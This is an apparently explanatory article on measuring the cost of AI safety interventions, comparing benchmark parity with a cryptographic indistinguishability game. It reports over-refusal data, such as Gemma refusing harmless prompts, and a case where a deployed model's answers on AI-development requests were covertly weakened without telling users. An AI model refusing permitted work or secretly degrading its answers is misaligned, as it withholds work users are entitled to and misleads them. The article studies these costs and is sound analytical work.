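# Defining costless safety interventions as indistinguishability from the unmodified model

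## What it means for a safety measure to cost nothing

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI model, or to the software around it, to prevent harm. For example, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may train a model to refuse dangerous requests or run a second program that checks what it writes. Such a measure can make the product worse, slower or more expensive, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax (or safety tax). A developer who claims that a measure has no alignment tax usually shows that scores before and after the change are about equal on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Cryptographers use a stricter standard, under which a change makes no difference only if nobody who uses the system can tell whether the change is there.

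OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., March 2026) is a good example of the benchmark argument. Guo and colleagues further trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to respect an order of authority among instructions. The system's own rules come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's, and then any text the model picks up from a web page or another tool. With a safety policy among its instructions, the retrained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of test cases, down from 6.6%, and the abstract reports "minimal capability regression". Accuracy stayed at 0.83 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and went from 0.93 to 0.94 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

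A developer who stopped there could call the training costless. But Guo and colleagues report two more rows, and the scores fell in both. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on private questions chosen to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Its score for response style, which is meant to reflect what users like, fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The paper calls these regressions slight, and the table gives no margins of error, so part of the drop may be noise. Still, these two rows are the closest to what users of the product get. Averaging all four rows, as the paper does when it compares other defences, gives a fall from about 0.73 to 0.71, which few readers would notice.

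If the table had ended after the science and mathematics rows, it would not have shown a loss of conversational quality, which the other rows measure. Even the full table would not show the loss of abilities that no row measures, such as fluency in Welsh or patience with badly worded questions. The science score could also stay the same if the model began to fail some questions it used to get right, as long as it gained as many others. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a general problem of measurement by proxy, in which scores can improve while the abilities they stand for remain uncertain.

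### A model as a probability distribution

Whether a user has lost anything depends on what the user had before, and with a language model that takes some care to state. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define a language model as a deterministic algorithm whose input is a prompt and the tokens written so far, and whose output is a probability distribution over the next token. To produce a response, a computer draws a token from that distribution, appends it, asks the model for the next distribution, and repeats until it draws a special token that means "done". The probability of a whole response x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

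P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · pₙ(xₙ)

where pᵢ is the distribution that the model gives after the first i − 1 tokens. The model fixes the odds, and the draw fixes the text.

The same model can produce different text from the same prompt, so "the same model" cannot mean "the same text". The AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that ChatGPT gives different answers when asked one question several times, because it samples its output. Commercial services vary even at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, traces such differences to the number and version of the graphics processors and to how many requests they handle at once. When a model reasons at length,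 a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

An unmodified model, then, can give different responses to the same prompt. Two systems count as the same here when they give the same distribution over responses to every prompt. Given the rounding results, anyone comparing two systems also has to keep the hardware and settings constant, or they may attribute a difference caused by a new graphics card to the safety measure.

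We call the unmodified model M, and the same model with the safety intervention in place, as the user encounters it, M′. M′ includes everything between the user and the model. If a filter replaces an answer with a refusal, the refusal is the output of M′, even though the underlying model didn't write it.

### Four interventions and where their costs fall

Interventions affect this distribution in different ways. Monitoring uses a second program (often another language model) to check what the model writes or does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong, but leaves the response unchanged. Filtering uses a classifier to check the request, the response or both, and blocks or replaces whatever the classifier flags. Fine-tuning, as in the OpenAI case, trains the model further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities, so it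 can shift the probabilities for any prompt, including prompts unrelated to safety. Watermarking uses a secret key to change how the system draws its tokens, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the text as machine-written.

Anthropic sells something close to a real pair of M′ and M. In June 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers that redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also redirect attempts at distillation, which is mass querying to train a copy. A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the safeguards lifted only in some areas, so it is not quite a bare M. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no redirection, and in those sessions performance is "effectively the same" as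 that of Mythos 5. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes their successors as one model too, with classifiers on top of Fable. The pair is a useful example because its costs appear in very different places.

A safety measure can make the content of responses worse without blocking them. Anthropic did this deliberately when it launched Claude Fable 5, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune. When the system detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, it weakened the answer without telling the user. The only notice was a paragraph in a 319-page safety document. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. By the company's estimate, the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected answer had been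 worthless, the average quality score over all traffic would have dropped by at most 0.03 points on a 100-point scale. No ordinary benchmark could detect that drop, even though the restriction affected all the work that some users did with the model.

Safety filters sometimes refuse legitimate requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's older filter raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer one refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic. Fable 5's safeguards are much less selective. Anthropic says it tuned them to be cautious and routed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

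How much the refusals reduce the model's usefulness depends on who is using it. The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on its suite of benchmarks, and DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports the results under two ways of counting. The overall index was 75.14% when refused questions were passed on to Opus 4.8 and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, which is nearly the same. On GPQA Diamond alone, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Counting every refusal as a failure is the harsher method, since a Fable user normally gets the older model's answer. But the refusals clearly affect a biochemist and a novelist differently, and the index averages the two together.

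The older of Anthropic's two filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. The newer one adds about 1%, mostly because a check that needs very little compute now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. In all of these cases, the answers that users read could be identical with or without the safety measure, but someone still has to pay for the extra computation.

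Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that external guards invariably slow responses and make systems more complex. A developer can avoid some of the delay by running the guard asynchronously, so that the user does not wait for its verdict. OpenAI sometimes does this with its safety classifier, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. However, the user may then read part of an answer before the system intervenes.

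Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated the developer's effort from other costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike's performance tax covers losses such as lower quality and refusals of legitimate uses. The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and human raters' pay. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed this tax at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the wait before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the team could reuse its code and data. These figures are old, but the categories still apply. Anthropic, for example, spent several months improving its safeguards before it released a model of Fable's class to the public.

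The list omits some costs. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could investigate attacks. A law firm might object to that more than to slower answers.

Comparing the responses of M and M′ can reveal only some of these drawbacks. Worse content and extra refusals change the distribution of responses, so a tester who sends enough prompts can in principle detect them. A tester who also times the responses can detect delay. Computing cost and effort can't be detected from the text, so even a proof that M′ answers exactly as M does would not rule out an increase in either.

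### How far apart two distributions are

Two standard measures quantify the part of the difference between M and M′ that shows in their responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. M gives each with probability 0.5, and after an intervention M′ gives yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.4.

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, an event being any set of possible responses. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

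TV(M, M′) = ½ (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1

This number measures how well a tester can tell the systems apart from a single answer. A tester who says "modified" whenever the answer is yes will say so 60% of the time when facing M′ and 50% of the time when facing M. The gap is 0.1, and no other rule for a single answer gives a larger one. If a coin toss decides which system the tester faces, the tester guesses right 55% of the time.

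The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to samples from the first:

KL(M ‖ M′) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.02 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions, but here it is about 0.02 in both directions.

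KL divergence is harder to picture, but it is additive. The divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Independent answers add in the same way, so 100 answers to the yes-or-no prompt have a total divergence of about 2 nats. Total variation distance can't add like this because it never exceeds 1. For the same 100 answers it is about 0.69. Although the shift is nearly invisible in a single answer, a tester who sees all 100 and says "modified" when 56 or more are yes is right far more often than not.

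The two measures can also give very different values. Suppose a filter removes one answer, which M gives once in 2,000 tries and M′ never gives. The total variation distance is only 0.0005, but the KL divergence from M to M′ is infinite because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. This reflects the fact that seeing the removed answer even once proves that the tester is using M.

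A benchmark question tests for one event, a correct answer. A modification can change the probability of that event by at most the total variation distance between the original and modified models' output distributions on that question. But an unchanged score does not imply a small distance. A modified model that gave all its old answers in French would keep its score on any test that grades only the choice of A, B, C or D, even though the total variation distance would be close to 1.

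There are two rival standards for calling a safety measure costless. Benchmark parity requires the original model M and the modified model M′ to score about the same on a chosen set of tests. Indistinguishability requires that no efficient algorithm that sends prompts and reads the responses can tell M′ from M noticeably better than by guessing.

Christ and colleagues adopted the indistinguishability standard for watermarks because if nobody can tell the two models apart, no user can observe a loss of quality on any task, including tasks without a benchmark. Detectable improvements also violate the standard. OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini improved from 0.79 to 1.00 on one of its tests of needless refusal, and a tester could recognise the modified model by that improvement just as well as by the lost conversations.

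## Measuring the cost with benchmarks

Early writers used "alignment tax" to mean the whole extra cost of making an AI system safe. The oldest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Christiano called it "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky's essay on the subject is titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, and EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates it to 2017. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry still includes developer time and extra compute in the tax, as well as lower performance.

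Developer time doesn't show in a model's answers, so researchers who compare models before and after safety training use a narrower definition. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a difference between two scores:

tax = (score of M on D) − (score of M′ on D)

Here D is a suite of general tests, and a positive number is a loss. The result depends heavily on D. For OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini, the tax was zero on the science questions but 5 points on the ChatGPT-like conversations. The number also doesn't identify the cause of a loss. Sun and colleagues study how safety training makes models forget other skills, but they note that the choice of training data, refusal calibration and benchmark sensitivity can also contribute to a drop.

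### How small a loss a benchmark can rule out

Suppose M and M′ each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. The measured tax is zero, but a different 1,000 questions would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how far a score typically lies from the average over the whole pool. This typical gap is the standard error, and for each model it is

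√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.26 percentage points.

If the two runs are independent, as when each model answers a different set of questions, their standard errors combine to √(1.26² + 1.26²) ≈ 1.79 points. The 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, so equal scores are compatible with a true loss of up to 3.5 points.

Developers can reduce the margin of error by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question. Suppose M and M′ differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions. The difference between their scores is then +1 or −1 on 100 questions and 0 on the other 900, which gives a variance of about 0.1. The standard error falls to √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01, and the margin of error to about 2 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and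 found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, which corresponds to a difference on about 16% of questions. A model and its safety-trained copy should usually be more alike than two models chosen at random, so 10% is a reasonable assumption.

A margin of 2 points doesn't mean that the test catches every loss of 2 points. It would miss a true loss of that size about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a loss δ with 80% probability, where v is the variance of the paired difference:

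n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

With a variance of v = 0.1, detecting a 1-point loss takes about 7,850 questions. In Miller's example, where the variance is slightly higher, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA Diamond, the science test in OpenAI's table, has 198 questions. For an example of that size, with questions that range evenly from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that a paired test can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each model answers ten times and the tester averages the results. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's own sampling, which Wang found is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant difference from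 11 points to between 2 and 4. Setting the temperature to zero would also remove the sampling noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour.

The margins also grow when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each of 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times the naive one.

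Researchers often leave out margins of error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, reanalyses one public ranking of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant. Published margins may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

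The usual significance test favours developers who claim that a safety measure does not reduce performance, because it looks for evidence of a difference and a small, noisy benchmark will rarely provide any. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who states in advance the largest loss that would count as negligible, say 1 point, and may claim parity only if the data rule out a larger loss. If the modified and unmodified models have exactly equal scores but disagree on 10% of questions, this takes about 2,700 questions at the usual 5% error rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts a design of this kind from earlier work on the side effects of faster inference. The design also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

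### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Even a perfectly precise benchmark score can hide a lot of change. Of the 800 questions that M answered correctly, suppose M′ gets 50 wrong, and of the 200 that M got wrong, suppose M′ gets 50 right. Then 5% of all answers have turned wrong and 5% have turned right, and accuracy is still 80%. If a is the share of answers that turn wrong and b the share that turn right, then

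change in accuracy = b − a, and flip rate = a + b.

The flip rate here is 10%, but the measured tax is zero because the model lost 50 correct answers and gained 50 others. A user who relied on the lost answers gains nothing from the new ones if the new ones are about something else.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that compressing a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. They mainly studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. Developers usually justify quantization as they do safety measures, by reporting unchanged benchmark scores. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy moved by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only the gentlest scheme left almost all answers unchanged.

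The balance between flips is surprising because, on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to, so random damage should lower the score. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the model being more confident when it is right. When Meta's Llama 2 70B answered questions correctly on the exam benchmark MMLU, its most probable option led the second by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it answered wrongly. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and more of the changed answers became correct than chance would predict.

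The compressed models also wrote worse. GPT-4 graded their replies in 80 short dialogues, and Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23 under all six compression schemes. When a user asked for books published after 1980, a compressed version listed some from 1954. This evidence is weaker than the flip counts because there were few dialogues and some of the smaller compressed models scored slightly higher than the originals. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, which may or may not correspond to a visible loss in a given use.

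Some flips come from random sampling rather than from the safety measure. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time, two runs of the same model will differ in correctness 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Dutta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing each model's most probable option. A tester who samples whole responses should first run M against itself to measure this baseline rate, then count only the flips above it.

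### From probabilities to flips

A developer may report a distance between probability distributions instead of counting flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well such distances predict flips, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The copies had rounded weights, missing weights or layers, or added random noise. Felicio had each copy and its original predict the next token after the same text. A flip here is a change in the most probable next token, which may or may not alter the final answer.

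The flip rate was close to the total variation distance averaged over tokens. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A distance of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the model's top choices have changed.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. When a change to the model is small, doubling it roughly doubles both the total variation distance and the number of flips, but quadruples the KL divergence. Flips therefore grow with the square root of the divergence, but reports usually average the divergence over tokens, so readers can't take the root at each token. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats at every token, while another has 0.04 nats at a quarter of its tokens and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01 nats, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the second should have about half as many flips.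 Felicio found this kind of concentration in mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and much less of it in ordinary prose.

This matters when comparing two published figures. The table gives the share of pairs in which the copy with the smaller reported distance had more flips. Felicio counted only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%.

| What the two reports have in common | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
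|---|---|---|
| Same model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models, different texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Felicio also registered predictions before testing new cases. On computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. For three models outside the original study, 37 of 38 copies made with standard compression software stayed within the expected band, although the typical ratio for one model fell to 0.91 on code.

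The ratio need not be near 1. If a model gives its two leading tokens probabilities of 41% and 40%, moving 0.6 points from the first to the second changes the top choice, but the total variation distance is only 0.006. A modification that did this at every near-tie would cause far more flips than its distance suggests. Compression doesn't cause these extra flips, and Felicio's explanation is that it disturbs a model much as random noise would. That explanation may not apply to safety training, which pushes a model in a chosen direction, such as towards refusing. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns readers not to assume that the result carries over without checking.

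Both studies are about compression, which has a different purpose from safety measures. A compressed model should behave exactly like the original, so every flip is unwelcome, but a safety measure should change some responses, such as instructions for making a weapon. Flips should therefore count against a safety measure only on prompts where the original response was fine.

### Prompts that trigger the safety mechanism

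Ordinary harmless prompts rarely trigger a safety mechanism, so a model that refuses half of all questions about poisons can still get a perfect score on an algebra benchmark. Researchers have therefore built over-refusal benchmarks, which consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, for example, includes questions like "how do I kill a Python process?", where Python is a programming language.

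Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used three such benchmarks to compare the cost of safety training across languages. They paired each of four open models with a version that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. A developer makes such a version by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts and removing it from the weights. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each benchmark and translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then read the two models' responses to each prompt, in both orders, and judged which was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons won by the version that refuses less, so 50% means the two versions tied.

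The table gives these win rates, averaged over the three benchmarks. Its last column has the two versions' average scores on ordinary multilingual tests.

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Safety Cost in the other five languages | Gap in points | Ordinary tests, with / without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | 66.0 / 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | 69.5 / 68.6 |
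| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | 68.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | 69.2 / 65.5 |

The alignment tax formula gives a negative tax on the ordinary tests for all four models, which would mean that safety training made them more capable. More likely, removing the refusal direction did some damage, which would also explain the low win rates in the first two rows. In English, the judge usually preferred the normal Gemma, even though it refused 22 of the 100 prompts in the hardest benchmark and the altered version refused none. The win rates therefore combine the cost of safety training with the damage from removing the refusal direction.

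The gap between languages is more reliable, because damage that affects all languages equally cancels out. Yoon and colleagues checked this on the ordinary tests and found that damage in other languages differed from damage in English by an average of only 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. With 300 prompts per language, sampling error on the gap is at most about 8 points, so Gemma's gap is clearly real, but Llama's could be zero.

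Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 everyday instructions to see whether ordinary prompts would reveal the gap. Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to −0.1. A developer who tested Qwen2.5 only on everyday requests would have concluded that safety training affects all these languages equally.

Refusals explain only part of the gaps in helpfulness. They explain most of the gap on the hardest benchmark, where Gemma refused 53 of 100 harmless prompts in Vietnamese. On the other two benchmarks, refusal rates mostly differed too little between languages to explain the gaps. The judge mainly preferred responses with more usable detail. In one case, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test security cameras, but the normal one listed ten checks and the altered one fourteen. Because judges may like longer answers, Yoon and colleagues repeated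 the analysis on pairs of similar length. Gemma's gap shrank to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's to 8.0. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese also judged about 100 pairs each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on the winner in 88 to 93% of the pairs that neither called a tie.

Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern, with a higher cost in English. Yoon and colleagues argue that its safety training works less well in other languages, which would leave those users less restricted and less protected. Their data support this only weakly, since safety training cut the rate of unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 in the other languages.

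The study also compares a safety-trained model with a real M, though only for a small model. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 examples, then gave one copy 20,000 more general examples and the other 20,000 examples of safe behaviour in English. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. The safety-trained copy was therefore somewhat less helpful in English, although this may partly be because it had less general training.

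### What benchmark scores do well

Benchmark scores show whether a change made a model worse, while flip rates and distances show only how much it changed. Felicio reports two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on a set of school mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered the model's accuracy on those problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Any measure of distance would rate the two as about equally costly.

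Benchmark scores also show where a loss occurred. If a table has separate rows for mathematics, conversation and Vietnamese, the developer can see from a fall in one row what to repair. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be all a customer needs when a benchmark closely resembles the customer's work. However, Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could no longer separate the best models well. Equal scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence that an intervention is costless.

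Benchmarks also require only the models' answers, whereas calculating an exact total variation distance requires the token probabilities of both models, which commercial services rarely provide in full. For any test with right and wrong answers, the flip rate can be calculated from the same answers as the accuracy. A developer who keeps the results of M and M′ on each question can publish the score difference, its margin of error and the flip rate without rerunning the test.

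## The indistinguishability game

Score differences and flip rates depend on which questions the developer chose. Cryptographers avoid this by letting an opponent choose the questions. They define security through a game, in which a scheme is secure if no efficient opponent can win noticeably more often than by guessing. Christ and colleagues wrote such a game for watermarks, but its rules work for any pair of systems, so a developer can also apply it to a filter, a monitor or a round of fine-tuning.

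### The rules

The opponent is a distinguisher, an algorithm that tries to work out which system it faces. A referee runs the game.

1. The referee sets up M′. If the intervention uses a secret key, the referee draws a new one at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, puts either M or M′ behind an interface.
3. The distinguisher sends a prompt to the hidden system, reads the response, and chooses its next prompt in the light of what it has read. It may also send any prompt to a second interface, which it knows to be M.
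4. When it has finished, the distinguisher answers "modified" or "unmodified".

The distinguisher's advantage measures how much its answer depends on the hidden system:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D answers "modified" when facing M′] − Pr[D answers "modified" when facing M] |

A tester that ignores the responses has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. Because the coin is fair, a tester with advantage A can guess right with probability ½ + A/2. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) defines the advantage as the distance between that probability and ½, so its figures are half as large for the same tester.

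Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if every distinguisher D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

| Pr[D^(M, M)(1^λ) → 1] − Pr[D^(M, M′)(1^λ) → 1] | ≤ negl(λ)

The superscripts list the two systems that D can query, and an output of 1 means "modified". The second probability also averages over the random choice of key. The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the key in bits, and polynomial time means that D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The term negl(λ) is a negligible function, which falls below 1/p(λ) for any positive polynomial p once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible (about 3 × 10^(−39) for a 128-bit key), but 1/λ³ is not.

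Cryptographers require the advantage to be negligible because a tester can repeat the test. A negligible advantage multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible, so an efficient tester can't gain a useful advantage through repetition. If the advantage were 1/λ³ per attempt, repetition could often produce a useful one.

Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that a version in which the distinguisher can query only the hidden system is formally equivalent. In practice, access to M matters because most customers of a commercial service have no copy of M to compare with. For example, few users of Claude Fable 5 could also query Mythos 5. Giving the distinguisher both systems is the cautious choice, since it can only make M′ easier to recognise.

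### Why passing the game limits every loss of quality

Zhao and colleagues explain that the guarantee of unchanged quality holds because any efficiently computable quality metric that gave different results for the two systems would itself be a distinguisher. A short calculation gives the largest loss in quality possible for a given distinguishing advantage.

Let s be any score between 0 and 1 that an efficient algorithm can compute from a prompt and its response. It might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or an AI judge's mark out of ten, divided by ten. Suppose the mean score is μ when M responds and μ′ when M′ responds. Now build a distinguisher from the score. It sends the prompt, computes the score of the response, and answers "modified" with a probability equal to that score. A response that scores 0.7 leads to the answer "modified" 70% of the time. Averaged over all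 responses,

Pr["modified" when facing M′] = μ′

Pr["modified" when facing M] = μ

Adv(D) = |μ′ − μ| = d

If no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above ε, then no efficient score can have means that differ by more than ε between the two models. The argument depends only on the range of s and on the fact that s can be computed efficiently, so it covers every such score, including scores for tests that nobody has written yet.

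For example, OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini won fewer comparisons with o1 on ChatGPT-like conversations than the original model did. A distinguisher could send one of those prompts, have the same grader compare the response with o1's, and answer "modified" unless the response wins. If the published rates are accurate, it would answer "modified" 34% of the time for the retrained model and 29% of the time for the original, an advantage of 0.05 from one prompt.

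A score can also depend on many responses together. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. The watermark would not lower a score for single pictures, but it would lower a score for variety across twenty pictures, which a distinguisher can compute with twenty queries.

The proof applies only to scores that meet three conditions. First, the score must have a fixed range, so the proof does not bound the expected financial loss from a very rare response that ruins whoever follows it. Second, the distinguisher must be able to compute the score, which may exclude the result of a ten-year clinical trial. Third, the score must not depend on the intervention's secret key. Christ and colleagues point out that if a developer publishes a watermark's key, anyone can detect the watermark, but the text is no worse by any measure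 that doesn't depend on the key.

### Benchmark parity as a weaker form of the same requirement

The construction also turns every benchmark into a distinguisher. GPQA Diamond corresponds to an algorithm that asks one of the 198 questions at random, grades the response, and answers "modified" if the response is correct. Its advantage is the difference between the two models' accuracies. A developer who shows parity on four benchmarks has therefore shown that four distinguishers have little advantage, and the people who trained M′ knew all four in advance. Indistinguishability requires that every efficient distinguisher have little advantage, including one that writes its prompts in Welsh and one that compares each response with M's.

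A distinguisher that asks only one question also misses most of the information in a benchmark run. Suppose M answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.80, and M′ with probability 0.77. Asking one random question gives an advantage of 0.03. A distinguisher that asks all 1,000 and answers "modified" if fewer than 785 responses are correct has an advantage of about 0.75. A developer may reasonably call the three-point loss small, but users who send many prompts can still notice it.

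### Compared with which model?

An advantage is always relative to some M, and developers have several candidates. One is the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. Almost any chatbot is easy to tell from its pretrained version, because the pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions instead of answering it. A comparison with this baseline therefore mixes the effects of safety training with those of everything else that turned the model into an assistant.

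A helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no safety training, is a better baseline for measuring the unwanted side effects of safety training, but it may not exist. If a developer mixes safety examples into every stage of training, measuring their side effects requires training a second model without them, as Yoon and colleagues did on a small scale with Qwen3-8B. For a filter or monitor outside the model, M is simply the same model with the filter or monitor switched off.

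Customers may care most about the previous release, since that is what they would lose. But the previous release already contains the older safety measures, so comparing against it doesn't measure their effect. Small differences can also add up across releases. If no tester can tell any release from the one before with an advantage above 0.02, a tester may still be able to tell the tenth successor from the original with an advantage of 0.2. A developer could truthfully call each step nearly costless even as the product became very different from the original.

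### Any prompt, or only ordinary ones

In the full game the distinguisher may send any prompt. Wang and Shang justify this by arguing that a prompt can steer a language model towards almost any distribution of outputs, so choosing the prompt amounts to choosing the model. For example, if the prompt asks M to repeat a sentence word for word, M has practically one possible response, and any change to it would be obvious. The full game also protects people with unusual needs, because its bound holds for each prompt separately. A developer can't offset a loss for biochemists with unchanged responses to novelists.

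A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent fails the full game on the first such request if M would have complied. For measures of this kind, a developer can at most claim that ordinary users see no difference. The restricted game formalizes that claim. The developer specifies a distribution of benign prompts, such as a random sample of last month's business traffic. In each round the referee draws a prompt from this distribution, sends it to the hidden system, and shows the distinguisher the prompt and the response. The distinguisher can still consult M, but it can't choose the hidden system's prompts.

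The price of the restriction is that the bound now holds only on average. Suppose a fraction w of the benign prompts comes from one group of users, and their mean score falls by d. A distinguisher can apply the score to that group's prompts and answer "unmodified" to all others, which gives it an advantage of w × d. If the restricted game allows an advantage of at most ε for one prompt, then

d ≤ ε / w

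For a group that sends half of all prompts, the loss can be at most twice ε. For a very small group, the formula may allow a total loss. Anthropic's covert limits on Fable 5 affected a fraction w = 0.0003 of requests, so a tester with one prompt drawn from all traffic would have had an advantage of at most 0.0003.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the size of ε. Yoon and colleagues found a gap between languages in Qwen2.5 on harmless prompts that look dangerous, but not on everyday instructions. Both sets are benign, but a developer who plays the restricted game with everyday instructions has made no claim about harmless prompts that look dangerous.

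### How differences build up over many prompts

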